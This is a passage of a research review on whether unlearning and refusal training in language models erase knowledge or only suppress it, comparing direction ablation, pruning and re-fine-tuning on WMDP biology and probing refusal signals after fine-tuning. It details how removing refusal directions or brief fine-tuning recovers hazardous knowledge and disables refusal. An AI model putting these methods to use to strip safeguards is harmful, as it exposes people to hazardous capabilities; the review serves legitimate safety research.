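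A cleaner test needs facts whose location researchers already know. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts about invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities, in models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to retain. For each group, they chose a random 5% of the eligible weights and let text about that group update only those weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers but largely missed the weights that held them, and the facts were easy to bring back. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the facts effectively and resisted attempts to revive them.

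Facts in an ordinary model probably don't occupy such a distinct set of weights, so the result shows what accurate localization could achieve rather than what is possible now. It also leaves open whether inhibitors are the reason other unlearning is reversible. A method that suppresses an answer without an inhibitor has to remove more of the answer's support, so later training has less to restore. SSIUU's resistance to retraining could likewise come from either of two changes, since its penalty limited the inhibitors and also made GD weaken positive influence in many more parts of the model. Disabling the inhibitors in a GD model would separate the two, because the support for the answer would stay as GD had left it.

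## Whether ablation restores as much as re-fine-tuning

If a small component accounts for most of the suppression in a model, disabling it should restore about as much ability as a short round of training. Łucki and colleagues were the first to compare the two, using the RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B, whose biology scores had fallen from 64.4% to below 30%.

### Three versions of Zephyr-7B

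Łucki and colleagues adapted the ablation used on refusal by removing a separate direction at each of Zephyr's 32 layers, instead of the same direction at every layer. They computed each direction as the difference between that layer's average outputs in the original and treated models on hazardous questions.

They also tried pruning. They scored each weight's importance for hazardous text and for MMLU, then set to zero the weights that mattered only for the hazardous text. In an ordinary model, these weights would help store hazardous knowledge, but removing them from the treated models raised accuracy, so many of them must have been suppressing that knowledge.

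For fine-tuning, the team trained a LoRA correction on only five examples from the forget set, going through them three times, which makes 15 steps. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, with the gap recovered in brackets:

| Version | Before | Ablation | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% (101%) | 54.0% (70%) | 62.4% (94%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% (45%) | 40.4% (31%) | 47.4% (51%) |
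| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% (62%) | 50.4% (62%) | 57.3% (81%) |

In the RMU model, ablation restored everything that unlearning had removed. (The extra 1% is about four questions out of 1,273.) In the NPO model, ablation restored nearly as much as fine-tuning, although neither restored much more than half. The difference between ablation and fine-tuning is largest in the DPO model, but it may not be reliable, because elsewhere the paper reports 56.1% for what appears to be the same ablation. That is 77% of the gap, nearly as much as fine-tuning recovered.

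Fine-tuning on five examples is very little training, so matching its effect is a low bar for ablation. With ten examples from the retain set, the NPO model reached 52.7%, closing 66% of the gap, and with 1,000 examples all three models recovered fully. Ablation, by comparison, recovered less than half of the NPO model's loss.

Some of that further recovery could be new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. A thousand passages of general biology might well help a model answer a few of the WMDP questions. This is less of a problem for the five-example result, because five examples can't cover much of a 1,273-question test.

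Ablation also did more damage than fine-tuning. It lowered MMLU from 52.1% to 45.6% in the NPO model and from 49.7% to 46.7% in the DPO model, while fine-tuning slightly raised both scores. The ablated directions evidently contained something useful as well as the suppression, so the models might have scored higher on biology if the directions had contained only the suppression. In a separate NPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity, ablation at every layer reduced MMLU to chance. Ablating a direction at layer 15 alone avoided this, but recovered only 23% of the cybersecurity gap, compared with 74% for fine-tuning. In the RMU model, all three interventions recovered between 93% and 95% of the cybersecurity gap.

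### How small the disabled parts were

RMU is also the only one of the three methods whose suppression was clearly in a small part of the model. Ablating directions at the three layers that RMU edits restored all the lost biology accuracy, and ablating only the direction at layer 7 brought it to 56.7%. In the NPO and DPO models, ablating a single layer's direction never brought accuracy above about 38%, which recovers roughly a quarter of the lost accuracy. Pruning didn't isolate a much smaller part of the model. Łucki and colleagues pruned 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. In a model with seven billion parameters, 2% is about 140 million weights.

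The three-layer result suggests that, at least for the biology questions, the part of RMU's effect that seemed to survive ablation was also suppression, which removing a single direction had missed. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had recovered about 71% of the biology gap and suspected that the rest was gone because training had repurposed useful neurons. If those neurons' old contributions had been lost, removing a few more directions should not have restored them.

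### Six versions of Llama-3-8B

In 2026, a researcher working alone ran a similar comparison on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three were made with RMU, NPO and gradient difference (GD). A fourth was made with IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know. The other two were made with variants of ILU, which adds a training term meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The ablation used the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous text.

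For fine-tuning, the researcher used GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. This makes the test stricter than training on biology, because arithmetic can't teach a model about viruses. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions:

| Version | Accuracy, ablation | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Gap recovered, ablation | Gap recovered, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% → 53.9% | 28.1% → 69.5% | 57% | 92% |
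| ILU-RMU | 34.3% → 57.9% | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6% → 56.4% | 26.8% → 49.3% | 64% | 48% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% → 42.1% | 35.2% → 40.4% | 19% | 14% |
| NPO-ILU | No confirmed recovery | 27.2% → 44.3% | – | 37% |
| GD | No confirmed recovery | 26.4% → 54.1% | – | 59% |

Random directions, and control directions built in the same way as the real one, produced no significant recovery. MMLU stayed flat after ablation.

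The GD result is not good evidence of revival. That model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.9%, which is chance, and fine-tuning raised it by almost 30 points. The training seems to have restored the model's general ability, and its biology score rose as part of that. In the other five models, MMLU changed by between −6.2 and +2.4 points, so a general improvement can't explain their gains.

Fine-tuning the RMU model on mathematics problems restored most of the knowledge that ablation had missed. That knowledge was still in the weights, but removing one direction was not enough to make it available. Removing a direction for each edited layer might have made up the difference, as it did in Zephyr, but the Llama experiment used a simpler ablation.

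For NPO, ablation restored more than re-fine-tuning, the reverse of the result in Zephyr. The comparison somewhat favours ablation, because the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for NPO, GD, IDK-AP and NPO-ILU and reported the best. Choosing the best of 16 can't plausibly explain a 30-point gain, but it could explain part of IDK-AP's seven-point gain. The two studies used different unlearned models, ablations and training data, so we can't tell from them which intervention restores more after NPO. Both suggest that ablation can recover a large share of the gap even when the unlearning loss doesn't specify a direction.

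### Removing the refusal direction instead

An unlearned model might still have its knowledge but refuse to use it. To test this, the researcher looked for a refusal direction in each of the six models and checked it on held-out harmful requests. Only ILU-RMU had a usable one. Ablating it lowered refusals from 98% to 0% but did not raise the biology score. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points, which is less than 4% of the gap. Ablating the matched and random control directions had no effect either.

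The same model recovered 61% of the gap when the researcher removed the direction computed from hazardous text. The direction that controls its refusals is therefore not the one that lowers its biology score. The test wasn't fair for the other five models, because ablation only partly reduced refusal in the RMU model, IDK-AP already complied with most harmful requests, and the GD, NPO and NPO-ILU models produced text too degenerate to interpret.

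The result is different for LUNAR, which trains a model to respond to the forgotten material as it responds to questions it already declines. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* reports about 45% recovery in a LUNAR version of Llama-2-7B after ablating a refusal vector, the average difference in activations between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. Ablating at about half strength worked best, while other strengths produced either gibberish or fluent wrong answers. Shen and colleagues had recovered nothing in Llama-2 by subtracting the vector that LUNAR adds, so a failed ablation at one strength is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

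### Equal totals and the same mechanism

In the ILU-RMU model, ablation and fine-tuning each recovered 61% of the gap. Fine-tuning may have switched off the direction that the researcher ablated, but the match is just as compatible with the two methods working through unrelated mechanisms.

It would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if ablation and fine-tuning restored the same questions. Ignoring changes due to lucky guesses, each intervention brought back about 300 of the roughly 500 lost questions, so we would expect about 180 to be restored by both through chance alone. To allow for questions that return easily under any intervention, researchers could also fine-tune the same model twice on different unrelated data and measure how much the two sets of recovered questions overlap. If ablation and fine-tuning overlap about as much as the two fine-tuning runs do, a shared mechanism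 becomes much more likely. An overlap no greater than chance would count heavily against it.

Lee and colleagues calculate their patching score separately for each forgotten fact. The average score distinguished models trained on the forget set from models that were not, with an AUROC of 0.971. Researchers could use the individual scores to find facts that remain almost intact inside an unlearned model, then check whether ablation and fine-tuning restore the same ones.

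Ablation and fine-tuning can produce similar scores while changing a model in different ways. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, made two chat models almost fully compliant with harmful requests, either by ablating the refusal direction or by fine-tuning on harmful answers. The scores were nearly equal, but restoring the original direction largely repaired the ablated models and did almost nothing for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning used harmful examples and damaged the models more broadly, so benign fine-tuning may work differently.

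### Whether the directions supply the answers

Most of these ablations used directions computed with the help of the original model, which still had the hazardous knowledge, so the directions may carry some of that knowledge back into the unlearned model. This concern is reasonable because Sharma and Trivedi found that copying the original Zephyr's whole activations into its RMU version did carry knowledge back.

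Ablation leaves much less room than full patching for answers to come from the original model. A full patch brings in a new state for each question, and that state can contain the answer. Ablation uses the same few vectors for every question and only removes something from the unlearned model's own activations. A fixed change might make the model favor the letter A, but always choosing A would score about 25%. The three vectors that fully restored the RMU model therefore can't supply the correct letters for most of the 1,273 questions, so the model must get them from what remains in its own activations.

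Łucki and colleagues also tested the objection directly. They computed the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. The table gives biology accuracy after ablation:

| Version | Using the original model | Unlearned model only, Wikipedia text | Unlearned model only, MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.9% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
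| NPO | 45.7% | 49.4% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 56.1% | 47.8% | 56.1% |

The better of the two directions computed from the unlearned model alone did as well as the original model's direction for DPO and slightly better for NPO. For RMU, it recovered 72% of the gap, while the original model's direction recovered all of it. Knowledge carried over from the original model could in principle explain the difference, but a less accurate direction is more likely. Hazardous and harmless texts differ in subject as well as in whether RMU adds noise to them, so a direction computed from this contrast captures useful content along with the noise. MMLU fell by three to five points after these ablations, but by less than half a point with the original model's direction.

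Sharma and Trivedi obtained a similar result for ELM, an unlearning method that also edits a few early layers. Removing one direction computed from the ELM model alone raised its biology accuracy from 24.1% to 39.4%, while a random vector of the same size gave 22.7%. The gain is less than half of the gap, but none of it can have come from the original model.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

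All the gap-recovered figures above depend on which of four letters a model assigns the highest probability. For NPO and DPO in Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues also used this format in training. They turned their documents on hazardous subjects into four-option questions and treated the correct letter and answer as the response to reject. Training therefore lowered the probability of the correct letter in prompts much like those in the test. When the team later fine-tuned these two models, they again used multiple-choice questions, this time with the correct answers.

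Some of the revival may therefore be specific to the format, since the suppression that fine-tuning removed may have been partly a tendency to avoid the correct letter. The recovered accuracy is still evidence of knowledge, because the models were tested on questions they were not trained on. Suppression can depend closely on format: an early DPO model trained only on prompts with the chat template scored 28.7% with the template and 46.8% without it. The team then trained the final models on a mixture of both kinds of prompt.

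The format also changes how often a model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues took WMDP questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually refuses to answer in words but gets right in multiple-choice form, then presented the questions with options and varied the instructions. Telling the model to reply with only a letter cut the probability that its response opened with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05, and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Describing the task as multiple choice, without asking for only a letter, left the refusal probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction to reply with only a letter seems to matter more than the presence of the options.

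The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads that most directly promoted the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal probability rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, at least in Llama. Refusal did not re-emerge in Qwen3-8B.

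This limits what the failed refusal ablation in ILU-RMU can show. The benchmark compares only the four answer letters, so a refusal can't be selected however probable it is, and the format may keep the refusal mechanism from having much effect. Removing the refusal direction would then leave the score unchanged even if that direction stopped the model from explaining the same facts in writing. The experiment shows that refusal doesn't cause the low multiple-choice score, but testing whether refusal hides knowledge in written answers would require open-ended questions.

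### Correct letters and sound reasoning

A correct letter also doesn't guarantee that the model can explain its choice. The researcher who tested the six Llama models had two of them write out their reasoning on questions that had become correct after ablation, and compared these with questions that had been correct all along:

| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
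|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, always correct | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, always correct | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The samples were small (the percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per row), so the differences between new and old answers could be partly due to chance. Much of the bad reasoning also seems to come from the unlearned models in general, because it was common on questions they had never lost the ability to answer. Only about 6.7% of the original Llama's answers were contradictory.

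Lucky guesses explain some of the rest. If the ablated RMU model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 53.9% then implies that k is about 39%, and that more than a quarter of its correct answers are guesses with no sound reasoning behind them. Guessing inflates the gap-recovered figure less, because the suppressed model also scores close to 25% by guessing, and subtracting its score removes most of the effect of luck.

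The NPO model is a more serious problem for the multiple-choice measure. Ablation recovered 64% of its gap, the most of the six models, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The probabilities of its answer letters may carry real information about biology, but nobody could get a usable explanation from it. The fine-tuning totals need similar caution, because NPO-ILU also remained incoherent, and a smaller, unblinded check of other answers after fine-tuning found a similar mix of sound and unsound reasoning to that found after ablation.

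## What re-fine-tuning does to the refusal mechanism

Ablating the refusal direction and fine-tuning on a few examples can each stop a model from refusing, but similar refusal rates don't show that they work the same way (premise 4). To find out whether they do, researchers have compared the internal states of chat models before and after re-fine-tuning.

Re-fine-tuning could erase the refusal mechanism, weaken it, or leave it intact and outweigh it with a stronger push towards compliance. The model would comply in all three cases, but its activations should differ.

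### Frozen probes on 138 benign fine-tunes

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five benign datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions or coding tasks, while GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medicine) contain problems with definite answers. The team trained LoRA adapters for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, using three random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They made another 18 by updating all the weights of two of the original models.

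Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in every model, while fine-tuning on GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B and fine-tuning on MedQA never did.

Cao and colleagues examined each model's activations at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues had compared. Activations at the last token of the request reflect harmfulness, and those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, reflect refusal. For each layer and position, Cao and colleagues used a frozen probe that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original model.

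The probes were nearly perfect in the original models, so accuracy alone could hide a large change. The team therefore also measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

separation = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

retention = separation in the fine-tuned model / separation in the original

If the means are 10 apart and the spread is 2, the separation is 5. If fine-tuning halves the distance between the means and does not change the spread, the separation falls to 2.5 and retention is 0.5.

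At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations had moved considerably, but those for harmful and harmless requests were still about as far apart as before. Loss of this distinction therefore can't explain why these models refused less.

At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 in the models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those whose refusal had held. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed in place. In the models with weakened refusal, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position. But the signal was still present, since the probe scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 98% of the time.

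A frozen probe can miss information that has moved to a different direction. When the team fitted new linear probes to the fine-tuned models, retention at the end of the template was 0.67 where refusal had weakened. Roughly half of the apparent loss was therefore information that had moved to a different direction, and the new linear probes couldn't recover the rest.

The result most relevant to premise 4 concerns the refusal direction, which the team computed as a difference of means at the end of the template, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and then froze. Median separation along this direction fell to 0.43 where refusal weakened and 0.88 where it held. Separation along the corresponding direction at the end of the request was 1.01 in both groups. Benign fine-tuning evidently shrinks the difference that defines the refusal direction, which is the same difference that ablation removes.

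### How closely the signal follows refusal

Harmful compliance generally rose more in models with lower retention at the end of the template. The rank correlation was −0.87 across all 138 models and ranged from −0.69 to −0.93 within single models. However, the same retention doesn't correspond to the same change in refusal in every model. Some versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation even though their refusal had weakened, while five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by no more than eight points.

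The pattern also held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had a median of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would comply with, so the ones it complied with weren't simply borderline cases from the start.

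Cao and colleagues also measured 40 of the LoRA runs, one seed for each model and dataset, at several points during training. The table gives medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal and the 18 that didn't:

| Training steps | Retention at end of template, refusal weakened | Retention at end of template, refusal held | Rise in harmful compliance, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
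| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 9 points |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 20 points |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 22 points |

The signal had completed most of its fall by step 25, when compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. We would expect this order if a weaker signal causes compliance, for example because refusal stops only once the signal falls below some level. We would also expect it if fine-tuning first changes how answers begin, which alters many readings at this position, and then weakens refusal in some other way.

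The control probe for request length helps separate these explanations. At the end of the template, it kept 0.72 of its separation in fine-tunes where refusal held and 0.58 in those where refusal weakened. The harmfulness probe kept 0.87 and 0.38, respectively. In all eight models, the harmfulness probe kept less of its separation in every fine-tune that weakened refusal than in any that didn't. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

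Because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, the probes might have picked up differences in style. Pairs with identical word counts gave almost the same result, 0.41 and 0.87. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the gap between the two positions was much smaller, at 0.80 and 0.96. On requests from collections the probes had never seen, retention where refusal had weakened was 0.46 at the end of the template, but it also fell to 0.84 at the end of the request. The claim that recognition of harm survives intact is therefore somewhat too strong for unfamiliar requests, although the difference between the two positions remains.

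Cao and colleagues "make no causal claim about either position", leaving open whether the weaker signal causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it.

### Frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning

Training on harmful examples disturbs the signal in a similar way. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to six chat models at the last token before the answer, after LoRA training on 100 harmful examples had almost eliminated refusal. The AUROC (the chance that a harmful request scores above a harmless one) was between 0.750 and 0.995 across models, layers and seeds. But in 49 of 72 cases, the original threshold classified no more than 60% of requests correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The probes still mostly ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but the scores as a whole had shifted past the threshold.

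Two controls make the surviving ranking less impressive. A classifier that used only the words in each request, without a language model, reached an AUROC of about 0.84. Probes fitted to the base versions of three of the models, which had no safety training, reached 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. Most of the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests therefore comes from pretraining.

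If recognition of harm mostly predates safety training, its survival in the 138-model study is weak evidence about whether the suppression component survived. The probe at the end of the template is more relevant, because its reading behaves more like a tendency to refuse. In the original models, it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that other researchers had written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%.

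### A late failure after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues propose a more specific account, in which benign fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm in place and disrupts the last stage of the computation that turns it into a refusal. They call this stage output routing. They updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and did the same with versions that had first been through extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. For comparison, they also trained each version with LoRA on the same number of examples:

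| Model and extra safety training | Attack success, before → after full fine-tuning | MMLU, before → after full fine-tuning | Attack success after LoRA | MMLU after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% | 24.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% | 11.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
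| Qwen, 256 examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% | 0.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% | 2.5% | 73.8% |

The team describes the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama lost about 14 points on MMLU, nearly a third of its margin over guessing. Training that does this much damage changes much more than a refusal mechanism. LoRA on 100 examples left MMLU almost unchanged, but it also left refusal mostly intact. Better evidence of a selective effect in Llama comes from LoRA training on 5,000 examples, which raised attack success to 44.8% while MMLU fell only to 65.3%.

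The rise in attack success doesn't seem to come from a few unusual examples in Alpaca. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data still raised it to 52.7% in the ordinary Llama model, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

One part of the evidence for a late failure is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to changes in each weight matrix. For 100 harmful requests, Guo and colleagues computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights, and averaged

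F = average of g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, called sharpness, measures how strongly refusals respond to the most disruptive small change to that matrix. After fine-tuning, sharpness for refusals in the second MLP matrix of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, while sharpness for answers to science questions was only 1.2 times as high. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell.

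Much of the rise in sharpness may reflect the loss of refusal. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.01 for a refusal word with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%. Gradients for refusals will therefore tend to grow whenever a model becomes less likely to refuse, wherever in the network the cause lies. This fits the team's finding that the earlier safety training had reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. It doesn't explain why sharpness rose only in the late layers, so the measure may still contain some information about location. However, sharpness shows where a further change would affect refusals most, which need not be where the fine-tuning made its change.

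Guo and colleagues also passed the intermediate states through the model's final matrix to see which words scored highest at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance words' scores rose earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning seems to have outweighed the refusal mechanism rather than erased it.

### What patching locates

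To find what caused the change in behaviour, Guo and colleagues copied activations between the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. They measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word. One layer at a time, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations just before the answer with the safety-trained model's activations for the same request. The effect grew with depth, and replacing the activations at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative. They concluded that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change.

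That conclusion doesn't follow from this test. Only a rescaling step and the final matrix come after the last layer, so a patch there copies in the result of all the safety-trained model's layers. It would restore nearly all of the margin whichever layers fine-tuning had damaged. The increase with depth is also weak evidence, because the team patched only one token position. After an early patch, the remaining attention layers still use the fine-tuned model's states at every earlier token. A more informative test would restore only the final layer's old weights in the fine-tuned model.

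Lee and colleagues avoided the single-position problem by patching the whole prompt and every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning, patching in the original model's state at layer 12 of 32 restored at most 5% of refusals. Patching at layer 15 raised the refusal rate to 77–91%, compared with 92–96% in the original model. The later layers still produced refusals when given the original model's state, even though they kept their fine-tuned weights. In the other five models, the jump in refusals occurred between 47% and 81% of the way through the network.

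Harmful and benign training may have different effects, so this doesn't directly refute the late-failure account. But the 138 benign fine-tunes are also evidence against it. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. The two studies agree more on the type of component involved. Cao and colleagues found that MLP outputs lost the most separation, with retention falling to 0.37, versus 0.48 for attention outputs.

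As a further control, Lee and colleagues patched in the original Llama's state for a different harmful request. At layer 27, this restored refusal to between 90% and 95%, about as much as the state for the matching request did. At layers 18 and 23, it restored only about half of the refusals, and the state for a harmless request restored almost none. By layer 27, the states apparently carry a general instruction to refuse, whatever the model has been asked, so a late patch may reveal little about a particular request.

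Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring attack success back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without more training, making the answer start with an apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 examples.

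Ten examples can't teach a model to recognise every kind of harm, so the model must have kept that ability. But base models have it too, and Guo and colleagues didn't test what the same ten examples would do to a model without any safety training. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the quick repair whether the old refusal mechanism came back or a new one formed. They also tested the repaired models on MMLU and two other general benchmarks, none of which measures whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

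### Putting the refusal direction back

Lee and colleagues tried to restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning by adding the original model's refusal direction to the activations, at various strengths and over various ranges of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting brought refusal back to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In the original models they tested, ablating the direction had lowered refusal to between 2% and 6%. Most refusals therefore depended on the direction before harmful fine-tuning, but adding it back afterwards was not enough to restore them, so the training must have done more than weaken the signal along that direction.

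In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting restored refusal to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, up from none. Adding the same amount for every request can't reproduce a signal that used to depend on the request.

A second experiment avoided that problem by adjusting the amount for each request. The team took the difference between the original and fine-tuned states at one layer and found the single direction that captured most of it. They then restored either the whole difference, only the part along that direction, or everything except that part:

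| Model and layer | Whole difference | Single direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |

The figures are refusal rates after each repair, from one fine-tuned version of each model. In OLMo, the damage that mattered at this layer lay along one direction. In Llama and Yi, neither part worked well alone, but the two together restored most refusals. A single weakened direction therefore describes the damage accurately in OLMo but poorly in the other two models.

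The changes to the weights overlapped with the refusal direction 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as with a random direction, so the training did act on it to some extent. But the overlap with a random direction is tiny in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of the change lay elsewhere. Kabir and Tiganj found that restoring the refusal direction repairs an ablated model but not one fine-tuned on harmful answers, which also suggests that fine-tuning acts mostly outside that direction.

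There is less evidence of this kind for benign fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports a test on a version of Llama-2-7b-chat trained on medical data. Writing the original refusal direction into the weights of one layer reduced one measure of attack success from 31 to 4 and another from 18.4 to 10.8, while a third rose from 1.4 to 2.8. The medical model already refused plain harmful requests, so the test concerns its resistance to more elaborate attacks. It suggests that strengthening the original direction can still help after benign fine-tuning, but not that the model was vulnerable because this direction had weakened.

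### Reasoning training that may mask safety

Training a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers often makes it less safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that this training leaves the safety mechanism in place but masks it with a strongly activated reasoning mechanism. This is the clearest proposal that later training outweighs a suppression component.

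The researchers studied two models trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). The models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of JailbreakBench requests, respectively. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt lowered these rates to 17% and 23%, so the models could behave more safely without changing their weights. Each model's accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 11 points, which led the researchers to suspect that safety and reasoning compete.

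To test this, they scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs. They removed weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety data. Harmful answers became much rarer, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

The random control makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the test is still weak. Given the two cut-offs, the team must have removed at least a tenth of the weights they ranked, so they didn't isolate a small set of weights. They chose the cut-offs by how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench, one of the test's two benchmarks, and built the safety data from the other. A lower rate of harmful answers could also come from answers that no longer make sense rather than from refusals.

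It is also unclear what safety mechanism the reasoning training could have masked. Li and colleagues note that the developers of these DeepSeek models didn't start from safety-trained ones, so any safety mechanism that pruning revealed must have come from pretraining or from the reasoning data. The experiment may show that reasoning competes with refusal, but it doesn't show that re-fine-tuning outweighed a component that earlier safety training had added.

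The team then trained LoRA corrections so that the reasoning models' states on harmful requests resembled those of the pruned versions. In four models, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 23–45% to at most 1%, and GSM8K accuracy fell by at most two points. One of the four, OpenThinker-7B, did start from a safety-trained model. But this procedure is itself safety training on harmful requests, so we can't tell from its success whether the old mechanism had survived.

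*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that in some reasoning models, a probe's refusal score drops sharply at the last few template tokens, between the reasoning and the final answer. The drop appears in models that do badly on safety benchmarks and is small or absent in safer ones. It resembles the loss that Cao and colleagues measured at the end of the template, but they compared two versions of a model, while this drop occurs between positions in one model.

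*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that in the late layers of reasoning models, words such as "Okay" overtook refusal words whether or not the model went on to refuse, because such words usually begin the reasoning. A compliance word that outscores a refusal word is therefore a poor sign of whether these models will refuse. It is a better sign in ordinary chat models like those that Guo and colleagues tested, which have no reasoning step in which to change course.

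In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that fixing the text of a model's reasoning removed much of the uncertainty about whether it would refuse. Ablating a refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in the four models they studied, but less reliably than in chat models and with some loss of general ability. A measurement at one token can therefore miss much of what determines refusal in a reasoning model.

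### Erased, weakened or outweighed

Erasure is the least likely of the three possibilities for ordinary chat models. If fine-tuning had erased the refusal mechanism, there shouldn't be a signal just before the answer that ranks almost every harmful request above the harmless ones, even if some of that ranking comes from pretraining. Refusal-word scores also shouldn't keep rising through the late layers.

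For benign fine-tuning, the evidence best supports weakening, because separation along the refusal direction falls by more than half where refusal declines and only slightly where it holds. Some outweighing probably also occurs, since compliance words gain strength. Together, the two changes can make a model comply when neither would alone. For example, the model complies if the push towards refusal falls from 8 to 5 while the push towards compliance rises from 5 to 6. Harmful fine-tuning does wider damage, at least in Llama, where restoring the direction brings back less than half of the refusals.

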